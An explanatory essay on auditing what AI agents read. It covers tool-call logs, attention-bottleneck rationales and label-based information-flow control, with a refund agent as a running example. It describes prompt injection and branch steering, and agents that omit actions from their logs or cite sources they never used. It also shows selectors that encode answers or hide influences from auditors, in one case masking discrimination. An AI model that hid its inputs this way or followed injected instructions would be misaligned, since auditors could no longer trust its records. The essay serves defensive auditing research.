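# Can AI agents be built so that their information access is auditable by design?

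## What it means to audit what an agent looks at

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, such as moves in a game or calls to software. Most agents that companies now use consist of a language model with ordinary software around it. They answer customers, change code and arrange meetings, and in doing so they take in information such as order records, policies, web pages and other people's email. An auditor wants to know afterwards what the agent looked at and what difference it made. An agent's information access is auditable by design if the agent is built so that it can't look at or request information without leaving a record, which is a stronger property than having a log that someone has to switch on.

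Regulators and safety researchers already ask for records of this kind. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, whose duties start to apply in December 2027, requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as auditable if an authorised party can reconstruct and check what it decided and did, both during a run and after it. It calls for developers to log inputs, tool calls, parameters and outputs, and also "the influence of retrieved information on decisions". Recording that influence is much of the difficulty, because software can copy inputs and outputs into a file as they pass but has no equivalent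 data to copy for influence.

### A refused refund

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) is a proposal from the software company JFrog for signed records of agent activity. It includes an invented log from a customer-service agent. A customer asks for a refund on order 44119 and mentions that 20 days have passed. The agent reads a file called support-refund-policy.md and looks up the order. Sixteen seconds after the question, it replies that it cannot issue a refund because the order is outside the 14-day refund window.

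The log records the agent's requests for the policy and the order record but not the contents of either, so an auditor can't use it alone to check that the decision fits both, as it appears to. The format that Kainan and Hershman propose allows a further entry with the result after each call, but the example has none. A signed statement that accompanies the log contains a digest of the policy file (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes), so an auditor could find the right version of the policy, but there is nothing similar for the order. The only evidence of the order's age in the log is the customer's remark about 20 days, and the agent could have refused based on that remark alone.

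### How an agent of this kind works

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts these weights, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. In pre-training, the long first stage, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text, and the weights come to store much of the information in it, including how shops usually handle refunds. The model can use this stored information, called parametric knowledge, at any time without requesting anything.

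Anything else the model takes into account has to be in its context window, which is the text it receives as input and is limited in length. The refund agent's window holds the operator's instructions, the customer's message and anything outside software has returned so far. The model processes this text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Inside the model, a mechanism called attention sets how much each token contributes to the next step of the computation. For the token it is currently processing, the model computes a list of numbers q (the query). For every token i that it may draw on, it computes two more lists, k_i (the key) and v_i (the value). A close match between query and key gives a large attention weight:

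a_i = exp(q·k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j / √d)

Here d is the length of the lists q and k. The step outputs the weighted sum Σ_i a_i v_i. The attention weights add up to 1, and because an exponential is never zero, ordinary attention gives every part of the input some weight. The refund policy and the customer's "hello" both contribute, in different amounts. A large model also does this calculation many times in parallel in every layer, so it has no single set of attention weights for an auditor to read. Designers who want attention to serve as a bottleneck, a narrow point through which all information of some kind must pass, have to change this step so that only a few parts of the input get through.

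The model itself only produces text. In the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, it "never runs anything on its own". To act, it needs tools, and the exchange with them follows a loop:

1. The operator's software sends the model the conversation and a list of available tools, with the form that each tool's input must take.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as an order lookup for number 44119.
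3. Software outside the model runs the operation.
4. The result goes into the context window, and the model runs again on the longer text.

Many agents also write out some reasoning before each call. Retrieval is the same loop with a search tool: the outside software fetches passages or facts from a store and places them in the window. Every request and result must pass between the model and the surrounding software as text, so that software can copy both into a tool-call log without the model's cooperation. When an operator runs its own tools, the requests and results pass through its software. But Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers and returns a list of what ran and what came back, so the operator depends on Anthropic for that part of the record.

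After pre-training, developers refine the model with reinforcement learning, scoring its outputs and adjusting the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. This training also shapes how the model makes requests. Anthropic, for example, says it optimized its Claude models on thousands of successful runs with certain standard tools. An outcome-only reward scores only the final answer, so an agent that reads the policy and refuses the refund gets the same score as one that guesses the refusal from habit. Such a reward gives the agent no incentive to look things up or to report honestly what it looked up.

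### How the log can mislead

The refusal may have come from the model's weights, since fourteen days is a common refund period and a model could produce the figure without seeing a policy. Operators try to prevent this with instructions. For example, the retail policy in *τ-bench* (2024), a test suite of simulated customer-service tasks, forbids the agent to make up information "not provided from the user or the tools". But the instruction doesn't change the weights, and an agent that breaks it leaves the same log as one that follows it. In other settings, developers want the model to rely on its training. Anthropic's guide advises against tools where the model can answer from training alone, and the log then has no entry showing where the answer came from.

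An agent may also read the right information without it affecting the decision. *LedgerAgent* (2026), a paper on tool-calling agents, includes a run in which a customer wants to return a tablet. The agent retrieves the order, which lists a gift card as the payment method. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the customer's profile, but the agent offers to refund $989.70 to the customer's Mastercard. The transcript contains every lookup the decision required, and only the wrong answer reveals the failure. The answer for order 44119 is plausible, so an auditor would not have that clue.

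The order lookup may also have returned something that the log left out. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that records a database call without its arguments or the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the action. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a joint exercise of the Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes, includes a refund scenario in which the customer's record carries an internal risk flag. The flag changes the procedure, and the agent must not reveal it to the customer. If order 44119 had such a flag, the agent might have refused because of it and correctly kept it out of the reply. A log without returned data would omit the flag too, so an auditor could not tell from the log whether the agent complied with a rule that depends on it. Nian and colleagues prove more generally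 that one missing field can make a rule uncheckable, however many other events the log contains.

Finally, somebody may have edited the log. After a complaint, an employee with access to the file could insert a line stating that the agent read the policy. If each entry includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before, a later change breaks the chain, and a digital signature ties the entries to whoever holds the signing key. Kainan and Hershman use a signature for this purpose and note that although an edited statement fails verification, nothing stops someone from deleting it.

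### The questions for every design

An auditor can put the same questions to any scheme for recording what an agent looks at. Completeness means that everything that could inform the decision passes through the recorded channel. The hidden risk flag violates it, and so does the remembered 14-day rule. Faithfulness means that what the record shows is what actually influenced the decision, which was not so for the gift card. Integrity means that nobody can alter the record afterwards without detection. And because developers go on training their models, each of these properties has to survive training, in particular training that rewards only the outcome. (Nian and colleagues use a wider scheme of five dimensions, which also takes in matters such as who was responsible.)

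A log can have integrity without being complete, but the two are easy to confuse because a signed log looks authoritative. Zhao shows the difference with a short proof. Suppose every email an agent sends needs prior approval. In one possible history, the agent sends two emails, both with approval. In another, it sends the same two and then a third without approval, which it leaves out of its log. The two logs are identical, so an auditor who reads nothing else must reach the same verdict on both, and either "complied" or "violated" would be wrong for one of them. The auditor can correctly conclude only that the log is not enough to tell. Signing the log does not help, since the missing email changes no signed entry. A second record kept outside the agent's control can help, such as one from a mail gateway that every message has to cross. The same reasoning applies to reading. If the refund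 agent had consulted one more file by a route that the logger did not cover, its log would be the same.

Faithfulness requires distinguishing access from use. An agent has access to a piece of information once it enters the context window. It uses the information if its decision would have been different without it, or with different information in its place. An agent may access ten documents in a step and use only one. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents, also separates the two, but it calls access "use" and calls use "depend-on". The surrounding software can log access directly, but it cannot log use, which depends on what the agent would have done with different input. To test that, someone has to change the input and run the agent again. For order 44119, an auditor could replace the policy with one that allows 30 days.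 If the agent still refuses a 20-day-old order, its decision did not depend on the policy period. If it also still cites a 14-day window, the figure probably came from the model's weights.

The session summary in the signed statement for order 44119 says the agent looked up the order and "applied" the 14-day policy. The log supports the first claim, but no entry in it could support the second, which is about use rather than access.

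### Who writes the record

How far to trust a record also depends on how it was produced. A model's architecture can guarantee an accurate record of what the model used as input. For example, a model can be split into a selector, which picks a few parts of the input, and a predictor, which decides from those parts alone. The list of selected parts cannot be wrong about what the predictor received, because it is the predictor's actual input. It doesn't show which of those parts affected the decision or what information came from the model's weights.

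A record that the model writes about itself has no such backing. When an agent adds a citation or explains its reasoning, it produces that text by the same process as the rest of its answer, and the text can name a passage that played no part in the answer. This happens in post-rationalization, where the model answers first and adds a source afterwards. Wang and colleagues call such self-reported links "declared" and rank them as the weakest evidence. They treat written reasoning the same way, as something the model emitted and "not an observation of the computation that produced the output".

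The software around the model writes the tool-call logs, so the model cannot misreport a request that ran, as long as the agent cannot alter the log. The operator of that software still chooses which fields to keep, and can change the log undetected unless another party holds a copy or a fingerprint of it.

The main designs differ along these lines:

| Design | What it records | Who writes the record | What it leaves out by construction |
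|---|---|---|---|
| Attention bottleneck | The few parts of the input that reach the deciding part of the model | The architecture, as it computes | Knowledge in the weights; whatever the selector drew from the rest of the input while choosing |
| External fact store | Each lookup and the fact it returned | The lookup mechanism between model and store | Facts that remain in the weights; whether the answer followed the returned fact |
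| Retrieval trace | The passages that a search placed in the window | The retrieval software | Which passages affected the answer; answers given without a search |
| Citations | The sources the model names for its statements | The model | Sources that had an effect and got no mention |
| Tool-call log | Requests to outside software and, if the operator keeps them, the results | The software around the model, or the provider's servers | Knowledge in the weights; the effect of each result on the decision |
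| Information-flow labels | The source or sensitivity of data, carried over to whatever is computed from it | Software outside the model | Which of the labelled inputs the model drew on; knowledge in the weights, which carries no label |

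## Theory: what limiting a model's input guarantees, and what it does not

The simplest attention bottleneck splits a model into a selector and a predictor. The selector reads the whole input x, which has D parts (such as words or pixels), and produces a mask s with a 1 for each part it reveals and a 0 for each part it hides. The predictor decides from a copy of x with each hidden part replaced by a blank.

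This design provides a guarantee called certification of exclusion, which *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes as the assurance that unselected input makes no contribution to the prediction. The guarantee holds however complicated the predictor is, because it depends on how the components are connected and not on what the predictor has learned. If the mask stays fixed, even rewriting all the hidden words can't change the prediction.

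Limiting a model's input works only if words are hidden before the model processes the text, so that the predictor starts from the revealed words alone. In a modern language model, each word's representation mixes in information from the words around it, so hiding a word after that mixing removes little of its information. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* that attention scores over such representations reflect unknown interactions between all the input words.

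The condition that the mask stays fixed matters even more. Changing a word can change what the selector reveals to the predictor, which can change the prediction. The model's prediction can therefore depend on a word that its predictor never receives.

### How a selection can carry the answer

Developers often train the selector and predictor together, since they rarely have labels for which parts of an input matter. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write the joint objective as

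maximize E[ log q_pred(y | m(x, s)) − λR(s) ]

Here y is the correct answer, m(x, s) is the masked input, and q_pred is the probability that the predictor assigns to y. E averages over the training examples and over masks drawn from the selector. R(s) is a penalty that grows with the number of revealed parts, and λ sets its weight. Two popular methods for explaining predictions, L2X and INVASE, fit this form. INVASE penalizes each revealed part, while L2X fixes a maximum number in advance.

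The objective rewards correct predictions from few parts, but it does not require the revealed parts to be evidence. The predictor can learn to infer the class from the choice of parts itself. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the class and there are no more classes (K) than input parts (D), the best solution to the joint objective reveals at most one part of each input.

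The proof counts the different messages a mask can carry. The predictor needs log2(K) bits to identify the class. A mask that reveals exactly one part can take D different forms, which is enough for a code in which part 1 stands for class 1, part 2 for class 2, and so on. The selector sees the whole input, so it can classify the input itself and reveal the matching part. Prediction is then perfect, and revealing more parts would only increase the penalty.

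Each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so the choice of one pixel can carry up to log2(784), or about 9.6 bits. Identifying one of ten digits takes only log2(10), or about 3.3 bits, so a selector could assign about 78 different pixels to each digit. A further lemma shows that a selector can use such spare capacity to encode how uncertain the answer is, with each mask standing for a different list of class probabilities.

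Jethani and colleagues trained L2X to reveal a single pixel of each image. It classified the digits with 96.0% accuracy, against 97.8% for a model that saw whole images. When they gave the revealed pixels to a model that had not learned the code, accuracy fell to 11.4%, about the same as guessing. The access record for this classifier shows exactly what the predictor received, but an auditor could learn almost nothing from it about why an image was classified as a 7.

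Their other main lemma concerns information that affects a decision but isn't used in its last step. Suppose the correct answer comes from a decision tree in which some features determine the branch and each branch ends in a calculation on its own distinct set of features. One selector might reveal every feature along the path, and another only those in the final calculation. Both allow equally good predictions, because the predictor can tell which branch applies from which features are revealed. But the selector that omits the branching features receives a smaller penalty, so training favors it.

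Jethani and colleagues illustrate this with troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. In patients with chest pain, heart imaging may best predict the risk of death when troponin is abnormal, while a chest X-ray may be the better predictor when it is normal. A jointly trained explanation would show the relevant image and leave out the troponin. The internal risk flag in the refund example could disappear in the same way. If a selector reads the flag and passes on only the strict or ordinary procedure, the record will contain that procedure but not the flag.

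Real training doesn't always reach this optimum. On three synthetic datasets with one branching feature, L2X revealed that feature for 24% to 62% of inputs and INVASE for 38% to 47%, although the lemma implies that neither would ever reveal it. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to incomplete optimization in INVASE and to larger budgets than necessary in L2X. So some of what these methods reveal depends on incomplete training.

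In text models, the same failure is called degeneration. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) describe a toy case in which a selector reveals the first word of a text for one class and the last word for the other. They also trained an earlier joint model to judge the appearance of beers from reviews, with a penalty for revealing more than 20% of the words. It tended to reveal color words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". Most of these reviews start with the color, so the model could sort colors into a positive and a negative group and use them as a code. Its accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model with the full text. This is weaker evidence than the single-pixel case, because color is somewhat relevant to a beer's appearance.

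A variant that Yu and colleagues tested on the same kind of review gives clearer evidence. Its selector first predicts the label and then picks words to go with it. The predictor was right 87.0% of the time from the revealed words, and a separate model that saw only the hidden words was right 85.8% of the time. Some of that second model's accuracy comes from redundancy in the reviews, but accuracy from the hidden words was only 74.6% with the original selector, which doesn't predict the label first.

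Liu and colleagues found that a misleading link between selection and answer can appear even when training doesn't reward the selector for accuracy. They trained a selector whose sole training objective was to reveal about 10% of each review, which made its choices close to random, and then trained a predictor on the fragments. The predictor reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A model trained on full reviews reached only about 58% accuracy on the same fragments, so they contained little sentiment. Their explanation is that a pattern can be unrelated to the label in the original data and still correlate with it among the fragments that one selector produces. However, the predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it may have memorized many of the training fragments.

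### Training the two parts separately

If joint training produces the code, an obvious remedy is to train the parts separately. Jain and colleagues do this in a method called FRESH:

1. They train a first model on full texts and use its attention weights or gradients to score how important each word is.
2. They keep the highest-scoring words, up to a fixed share of the text.
3. They train a new predictor on these extracts only.

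The importance scores don't have to be faithful to anything, because the predictor receives only the extract, however it was chosen. With 30% of each movie review, FRESH reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for the full text and 0.87 for an earlier joint model. The loss was larger on short sentences cut to 20% of their length, where F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.81.

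Jain and colleagues call the extracts faithful by construction, which is true in that the predictor received nothing else, but they admit that the approach "cannot readily say why this specific rationale was selected". Separate training removes the reward for encoding the label in the choice of words, but such a code can still arise. The first model has learned to predict the label, so the words it scores highly may differ between classes in ways that have little to do with evidence. The new predictor trains on those extracts and can learn any such pattern. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the near-random selector was also fixed before the predictor learned from its fragments. Jethani and colleagues make the same objection to ROAR, an evaluation method that retrains a model on masked inputs, because the retrained model can also learn the code.

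The extract may also not contain enough to decide from. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, studied pipelines in which one model writes an explanation and another answers from the explanation alone. One question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, with the options "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time, but it was written to accompany the question, which the answering model doesn't see. Adding the input to human-written explanations raised accuracy by 12.2 points on one set of commonsense questions, by 5.6 on an earlier version of that set, and by only 1.1 on a third dataset, whose annotators were told to write self-contained explanations. These explanations are new text rather than selections from the input,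 but an extract has the same weakness when a task requires reasoning over the whole input. Developers then have a reason to let more of the input through, and a record that lists most of the input is of little help to an auditor.

### A predictor trained on random subsets

REAL-X, the remedy that Jethani and colleagues propose, trains the predictor to answer from a random subset of each training example. Each part independently has a 50% chance of being revealed. The selector still learns to reveal only a few parts that let the predictor answer well, but the predictor never trains on the selector's masks, so it cannot learn a code from them.

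The proof that this works relies on the coin flips being independent of the input and the answer. The training objective then splits into one term for each possible subset, and each term is largest when the predictor gives the true probability of the answer given the values in that subset. The position of a lone pixel no longer reveals anything about the digit beyond what the pixel's value reveals.

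The same training produces a detector, EVAL-X. An auditor trains an independent model on random subsets and applies it to the selections of the method under test. If accuracy collapses, the selections were carrying information that the revealed values don't contain. On the MNIST digits, Jethani and colleagues found:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
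| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

On the synthetic datasets, REAL-X revealed the branching feature every time, although up to 11% of what it revealed was irrelevant, compared with 1% to 3% for INVASE. Two radiologists ranked four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, where 1 is best.

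EVAL-X uses one network to estimate probabilities for an enormous number of feature subsets. For the synthetic data, which had 11 features, Jethani and colleagues could check it against 2,048 separate models, one for each subset, and its scores were only slightly too low. That check isn't possible for images with 784 pixels. EVAL-X also trains on images with about half the pixels revealed, chosen by coin flips, so it practically never sees an image with only one pixel revealed, and its 11.4% is an extrapolation. The conclusion about L2X hardly depends on the exact figure, because one gray value at a known position can't identify a digit 96% of the time.

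A more serious limit is that a selector can steer the decision without any code, by revealing evidence from only one side. Suppose a review praises a beer's color and complains about its smell. A selector that reads the whole review and classifies it as positive can reveal only the praise. The predictor correctly estimates that reviews with such praise tend to be positive, and EVAL-X gives the same answer. Every revealed word is genuine evidence, but the record omits the complaint and the fact that the selector weighed it against the praise.

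### An adversarial selector

Several groups have tried to prevent such omissions by training an additional model against the selector. Yu and colleagues train this model to predict the label from the hidden words alone, and train the selector to make that difficult. In the variant whose selector predicts the label first, this reduced the accuracy of predictions from hidden words from 85.8% to 73.6%, and the predictor's own accuracy from 87.0% to 85.3%. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) instead use an opponent that picks misleading words from texts of the other class. They prove that the best strategy against it is to reveal words that really indicate the class, so a code such as a comma for one class and a period for the other would fail. But the proof assumes that words occur independently of one another within each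 class, which isn't true of language.

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. Its design takes its names from a kind of interactive proof in complexity theory. Arthur is the predictor, and Merlin and Morgana are selectors that choose which parts of the same input to show Arthur. Merlin is trained to lead Arthur to the correct class, and Morgana is trained to lead Arthur to the wrong one. Arthur isn't told which of them made a selection and may answer "don't know".

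Suppose that pictures of boats and of islands all contain sea and sky, and that Merlin uses these as a code, revealing sea for boats and sky for islands. Morgana can then reveal the sky in a picture of a boat, and Arthur answers "island". Arthur can avoid this only by answering "don't know" to both sea and sky, which makes the code useless. One-sided evidence has the same problem. If Merlin reveals the praise in a mixed review, Morgana can reveal the complaint.

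The main theorem makes this precise for two classes. Arthur fails on an input if he doesn't name the correct class from Merlin's selection, or if Morgana has a selection that makes him name the wrong one. For a given Merlin, let ε be the share of inputs on which the best possible Arthur fails against the best possible Morgana. Then some subset D′ of the data contains at least a share 1 − ε of all inputs, and within D′ Merlin's selections completely determine the class.

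Let D′ be the inputs on which Arthur doesn't fail. Suppose Merlin reveals a feature z in one of them, and Arthur correctly answers "boat". If some island picture in D′ also contained z, Morgana could reveal z there and Arthur would wrongly answer "boat". Arthur would then fail on that picture, so it could not be in D′. Therefore, every picture in D′ that contains z shows a boat.

This guarantee would be more useful if it held for all the data, but Wäldchen and colleagues use an invented set of 14 pictures to show why it doesn't. The first class has six pictures with a different fish in each, and one picture with six different fruits. The second class has six pictures with one of those fruits in each, and one picture with all six fish. Merlin reveals a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. This works on the 12 pictures with a single object and fails on the other two, so ε is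 1/7. Yet each fish appears once in each class, so seeing a particular fish gives Arthur no information about the class. The error rate is low because all the counterexamples are in two pictures. With 99 fish and 99 fruits, Arthur would fail on only 1% of pictures, and each object would still be uninformative.

Wäldchen and colleagues call this lopsidedness asymmetric feature correlation and measure it with a number κ, which is 6 in the example with 14 pictures. A second theorem includes κ and so covers the whole dataset, and it allows all three models to be imperfect. It gives a lower bound on Merlin's average precision P. This is the chance that an input containing a feature that Merlin revealed elsewhere belongs to the same class as the input where Merlin revealed it:

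P ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

In this formula, ε_c is how often Arthur fails to give the correct class from Merlin's selection, and ε_s is how often Morgana makes Arthur give a wrong answer, each measured on the class where it is higher. B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller, and α compares Morgana's success with Merlin's on inputs that contain Merlin's features. Wäldchen and colleagues call the two success rates completeness and soundness, but completeness here does not refer to whether a record is complete. Precision then implies that a revealed feature carries, on average, at least H(class) − H_b(P) bits about the class, where H(class) is the uncertainty about the class beforehand and H_b(P) = −P log2(P) − (1 − P) log2(1 − P).

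With two equally common classes, error rates of 5% and α = 1, the bounds depend heavily on κ. If κ is 1, precision is at least 0.90, and a revealed feature carries at least 0.53 of the 1 bit needed. If κ is 6, these bounds fall to 0.71 and 0.13. If κ is 100, the bound on precision is 0.11, which is useless because an uninformative feature already has a precision of 0.5.

Anyone can measure the two error rates on test data, but Wäldchen and colleagues state that they currently can't confirm that a dataset has a small κ. They prove that κ is at most the number of features in an input, but that number roughly doubles with every added pixel if any set of pixels counts as a feature. They conjecture that Merlin would find it hard to discover a damaging set of features even where one exists. In tests on pairs of MNIST digits, the bound calculated with modest values of κ and α always stayed below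 the measured precision. This supports the assumption for small, simple images.

One experiment by Wäldchen and colleagues is close to an audit. They trained a classifier on census data to accept only men, with one attribute revealed per person, and penalized Merlin for revealing sex. When training ignored Morgana, Merlin revealed education for men and working hours for women, so the classifier still discriminated but the revealed attributes looked innocent. When training required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin revealed sex again despite the penalty. A heavier penalty stopped that and the discrimination ended, but accuracy fell to 45%. The researchers had removed marital status and relationship from the data for this test. Merlin could otherwise have used them as stand-ins for sex, because they correlate with it in the data itself and not only in the selections.

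They suggest that an auditor could test a commercial classifier with their own Morgana, but the test would be valid only if that Morgana had as much computing power as the company's Merlin. For a small table, the auditor can test every selection, since there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven of 14 attributes. They also point out that the adversary of Yu and colleagues does not catch the fish-and-fruit code, because once the only object in a picture has gone to the predictor, the rest of the picture contains nothing the adversary can use.

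In more recent work, Liu and colleagues build on these ideas by adding an attacker that looks for fragments the predictor assigns to the wrong class, then training the predictor to treat those fragments as uninformative. The attacker usually succeeded against ordinary joint models, which is further evidence that such models rely on codes. After the added training, it succeeded about half the time, which is no better than chance. On reviews of beer appearance with about 10% of words revealed, the overlap between the revealed words and those people had marked as relevant rose from an F1 of 48.8 to 57.8 out of 100. They also note that earlier remedies for degeneration sometimes fail.

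*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) addresses the poor performance of Merlin-Arthur training on large images. The system converts an image into scores for many concepts, such as objects or properties, and Merlin and Morgana then select among the concepts. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this version reached 83% accuracy, compared with 15% for the version that selects pixels. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the concept version reached 67%, the pixel version 35% and an ordinary network 76%. The pixel version still resisted Morgana 96% of the time on CIFAR-100, because "don't know" counts as resistance. High resistance therefore means little unless accuracy is high too.

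When the model is given concepts instead of pixels, the record can show which concepts were excluded but no longer which pixels, because the concept extractor reads the whole image and a revealed score can contain information from any part of it. Turan and colleagues also acknowledge that κ and α can't in general be estimated from data, and they use the theory as motivation without measuring it in their experiments. The version that works on realistic images therefore has good test results but no calculated guarantee.

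### From one classification to many steps

These theorems concern a single decision about an input from a fixed source of data, but an agent makes many decisions, and each can change what it sees next. Exclusion can still be certified at each step, because an input that the selector hides can't reach the predictor at that step. But a predictor with memory can act at step 40 on information it received at step 3, and the mask for step 40 won't show this, so the auditor needs a record of everything the predictor has received so far. A selector with memory can also make a choice at step 40 that encodes something it read at step 3 and never revealed. Both points apply to an agent that plays a game through an attention bottleneck.

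The amount of information a selector could encode in its choices grows with every step. Choosing one of 784 pixels at each of 100 steps could encode about 960 bits in total. Choosing ten passages out of 1,000 could encode about 78 bits each time, while specifying a decision to refund, refuse or escalate takes fewer than two.

The refund agent has no separate selector, because the same language model requests files and makes the decision. If it never requested a file and nothing else supplied the contents, the file can't have affected that run, except through what the model already knew from training. The problem of codes returns when a second model reads the full files and chooses what to pass on, as a trained search component or a subordinate agent might. If that model writes summaries, it has even more room for a code than a mask provides, because it also chooses the words. Training the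 pair with an outcome-only reward resembles using the joint objective, because it rewards right answers without constraining what the selection means.

The remedies are harder to transfer to agents. REAL-X needs a correct answer for each input, but a long task may provide only one score at the end. Its proof also requires the random masks to be independent of the data, and an agent that sees a random half of its inputs will act differently and so encounter different situations. In a Merlin-Arthur game, Morgana would have to search over whole sequences of selections, and an early misleading selection could change the later inputs. Turan and colleagues mention Variational Information Pursuit, which selects one query after another, but only as a complementary approach to classification. A bound like the one for P would need a version of κ for sequences of observations, and κ already cannot be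 determined for single photographs.

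## Theory: tracking data with labels outside the model

Developers can also record an agent's information access without changing the model, by tracking the data outside it. Software gives each piece of data an information-flow label that records its source or sensitivity, and copies the label to whatever the agent computes from that data. Computer scientists have studied this technique, called information-flow control, since the 1970s. Developers now apply it to agents mainly to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them. It also helps auditors, because the label on an action covers every source that could have contributed to it.

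### How labels combine

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) uses two kinds of label. A confidentiality label shows who may read the data, either by marking the data public or secret or by listing the permitted readers. A trustworthiness label (the literature calls it an integrity label) shows whether an outsider could have tampered with the data.

Data derived from several inputs takes the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as every input's label. If z is derived from x and y, its label is ℓ_z = ℓ_x ⊔ ℓ_y. For example, if Alice, Bob and Carol may read x, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read y, then only Bob and Carol may read a text that combines them. Likewise, data derived from both trusted and untrusted inputs is labeled untrusted.

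In an ordinary program, software can track which variables feed into which results. It can't do this inside a language model, where every part of the input may affect every word of the output. Costa and colleagues therefore treat the model as opaque and conservatively give its output the combined labels of everything in its context window. The labels still apply when the model translates or paraphrases a source, because they don't depend on the wording.

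### A private record, a web page and an email

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a system in which software called a planner decides what enters the model's context and handles the model's tool calls. Suppose a support employee asks the refund agent to look up order 44119, check the courier's web page for delays and email a summary to the customer, whose address is in the request. The order record is trusted, but only the support team and the customer may read it. The web page is public and untrusted.

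A basic planner with labels puts both results into the context. The context is then untrusted and restricted to those readers, and so is every later tool call. If the policy allows emails only from a trusted context, the software blocks this email, even though the request was harmless.

FIDES keeps restricted data out of the context:

1. The employee's request enters the context as trusted and public.
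2. The model calls the order lookup. The record's label is more restrictive than the context's, so the planner stores the record in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model fetches the web page, and the planner stores it in a second variable for the same reason.
4. The model asks a separate, quarantined model, which has no tools, to write a summary from the two variables. The summary goes into a third variable, labeled as untrusted and readable by the support team and the customer.
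5. The model requests an email to the customer with the third variable as its text. The software inserts the text, then checks the labels before it sends anything.

The policy might require that the decision to send and the recipient's address come from a trusted context, and that the recipient may read the text. All three conditions hold, so the email goes out. An instruction on the web page to forward the order to a stranger would never reach the planning model. The quarantined model might follow the instruction and write a misleading summary, but it cannot send anything. An address taken from the page would be untrusted and fail the check.

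Some tasks require the planning model to see what is in a variable, for instance if it should email the customer only when there is a delay. It can inspect the whole page, which makes its context untrusted for the rest of the run. It can also have the quarantined model answer yes or no and inspect only that answer. Untrusted data then contributes a single bit to the plan, and a policy may accept this. (In their tests, Costa and colleagues left out such restricted answers and hid only untrusted data, so the order record would have entered the context.)

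### What the labels guarantee

Costa and colleagues show that label tracking with policy checks can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. They model the sequence of steps in a run as a function g that maps the initial contents of the tools' data stores to new contents. Explicit secrecy requires that if two initial states d₁ and d₂ have identical public data, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) do too. This means that when the sequence of steps is fixed, secret data cannot affect public data.

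The path an agent takes may depend on secrets. Suppose the agent emails only customers whose records carry the internal risk flag. No email mentions the flag, but anyone who sees which customers were emailed can infer who is flagged. Attention bottlenecks have a similar gap, because their guarantee holds only while the selector's choice stays fixed. A stronger property, noninterference, would cover the choice of path too. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive for agents, since it would in effect forbid any publicly visible call after the agent has read something secret.

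The guarantee also assumes that the user, the operator's instructions, the model and the tool descriptions are trusted and public, and that the attacker can't see the exchanges with the model. The formal argument treats the model as deterministic. The labels on the original data must be correct, and the software needs complete information about what each tool reads and writes. The guarantee doesn't cover leaks through timing or the size of network messages.

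### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, a privileged model receives only the trusted request and writes the whole plan as a short program in restricted Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs structured values from untrusted text, a quarantined model extracts them. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers.

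One of their sample plans reads the messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends a message to that address. An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a step to the plan but can supply a false address. The interpreter therefore runs a policy check before each tool call, which can block a message to an address that came from an untrusted channel.

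The plan gives an auditor a list of the agent's possible requests, written before the agent has read any outside data. *CaMeLoT* adds a program that checks the plan in advance. The program converts the plan into a diagram of possible steps and checks every path against rules such as "no one isolates a computer from the network without approval." Some paths in the diagram could never occur, so the program may reject safe plans.

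Planning in advance has drawbacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that the privileged model has to write code that processes a tool's output before it has seen any, so developers must describe the format of every tool's results beforehand. Untrusted data can also still determine which branch of the plan runs. In what *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls branch steering, an attacker changes what the agent observes so that the agent takes a legitimate branch that serves the attacker.

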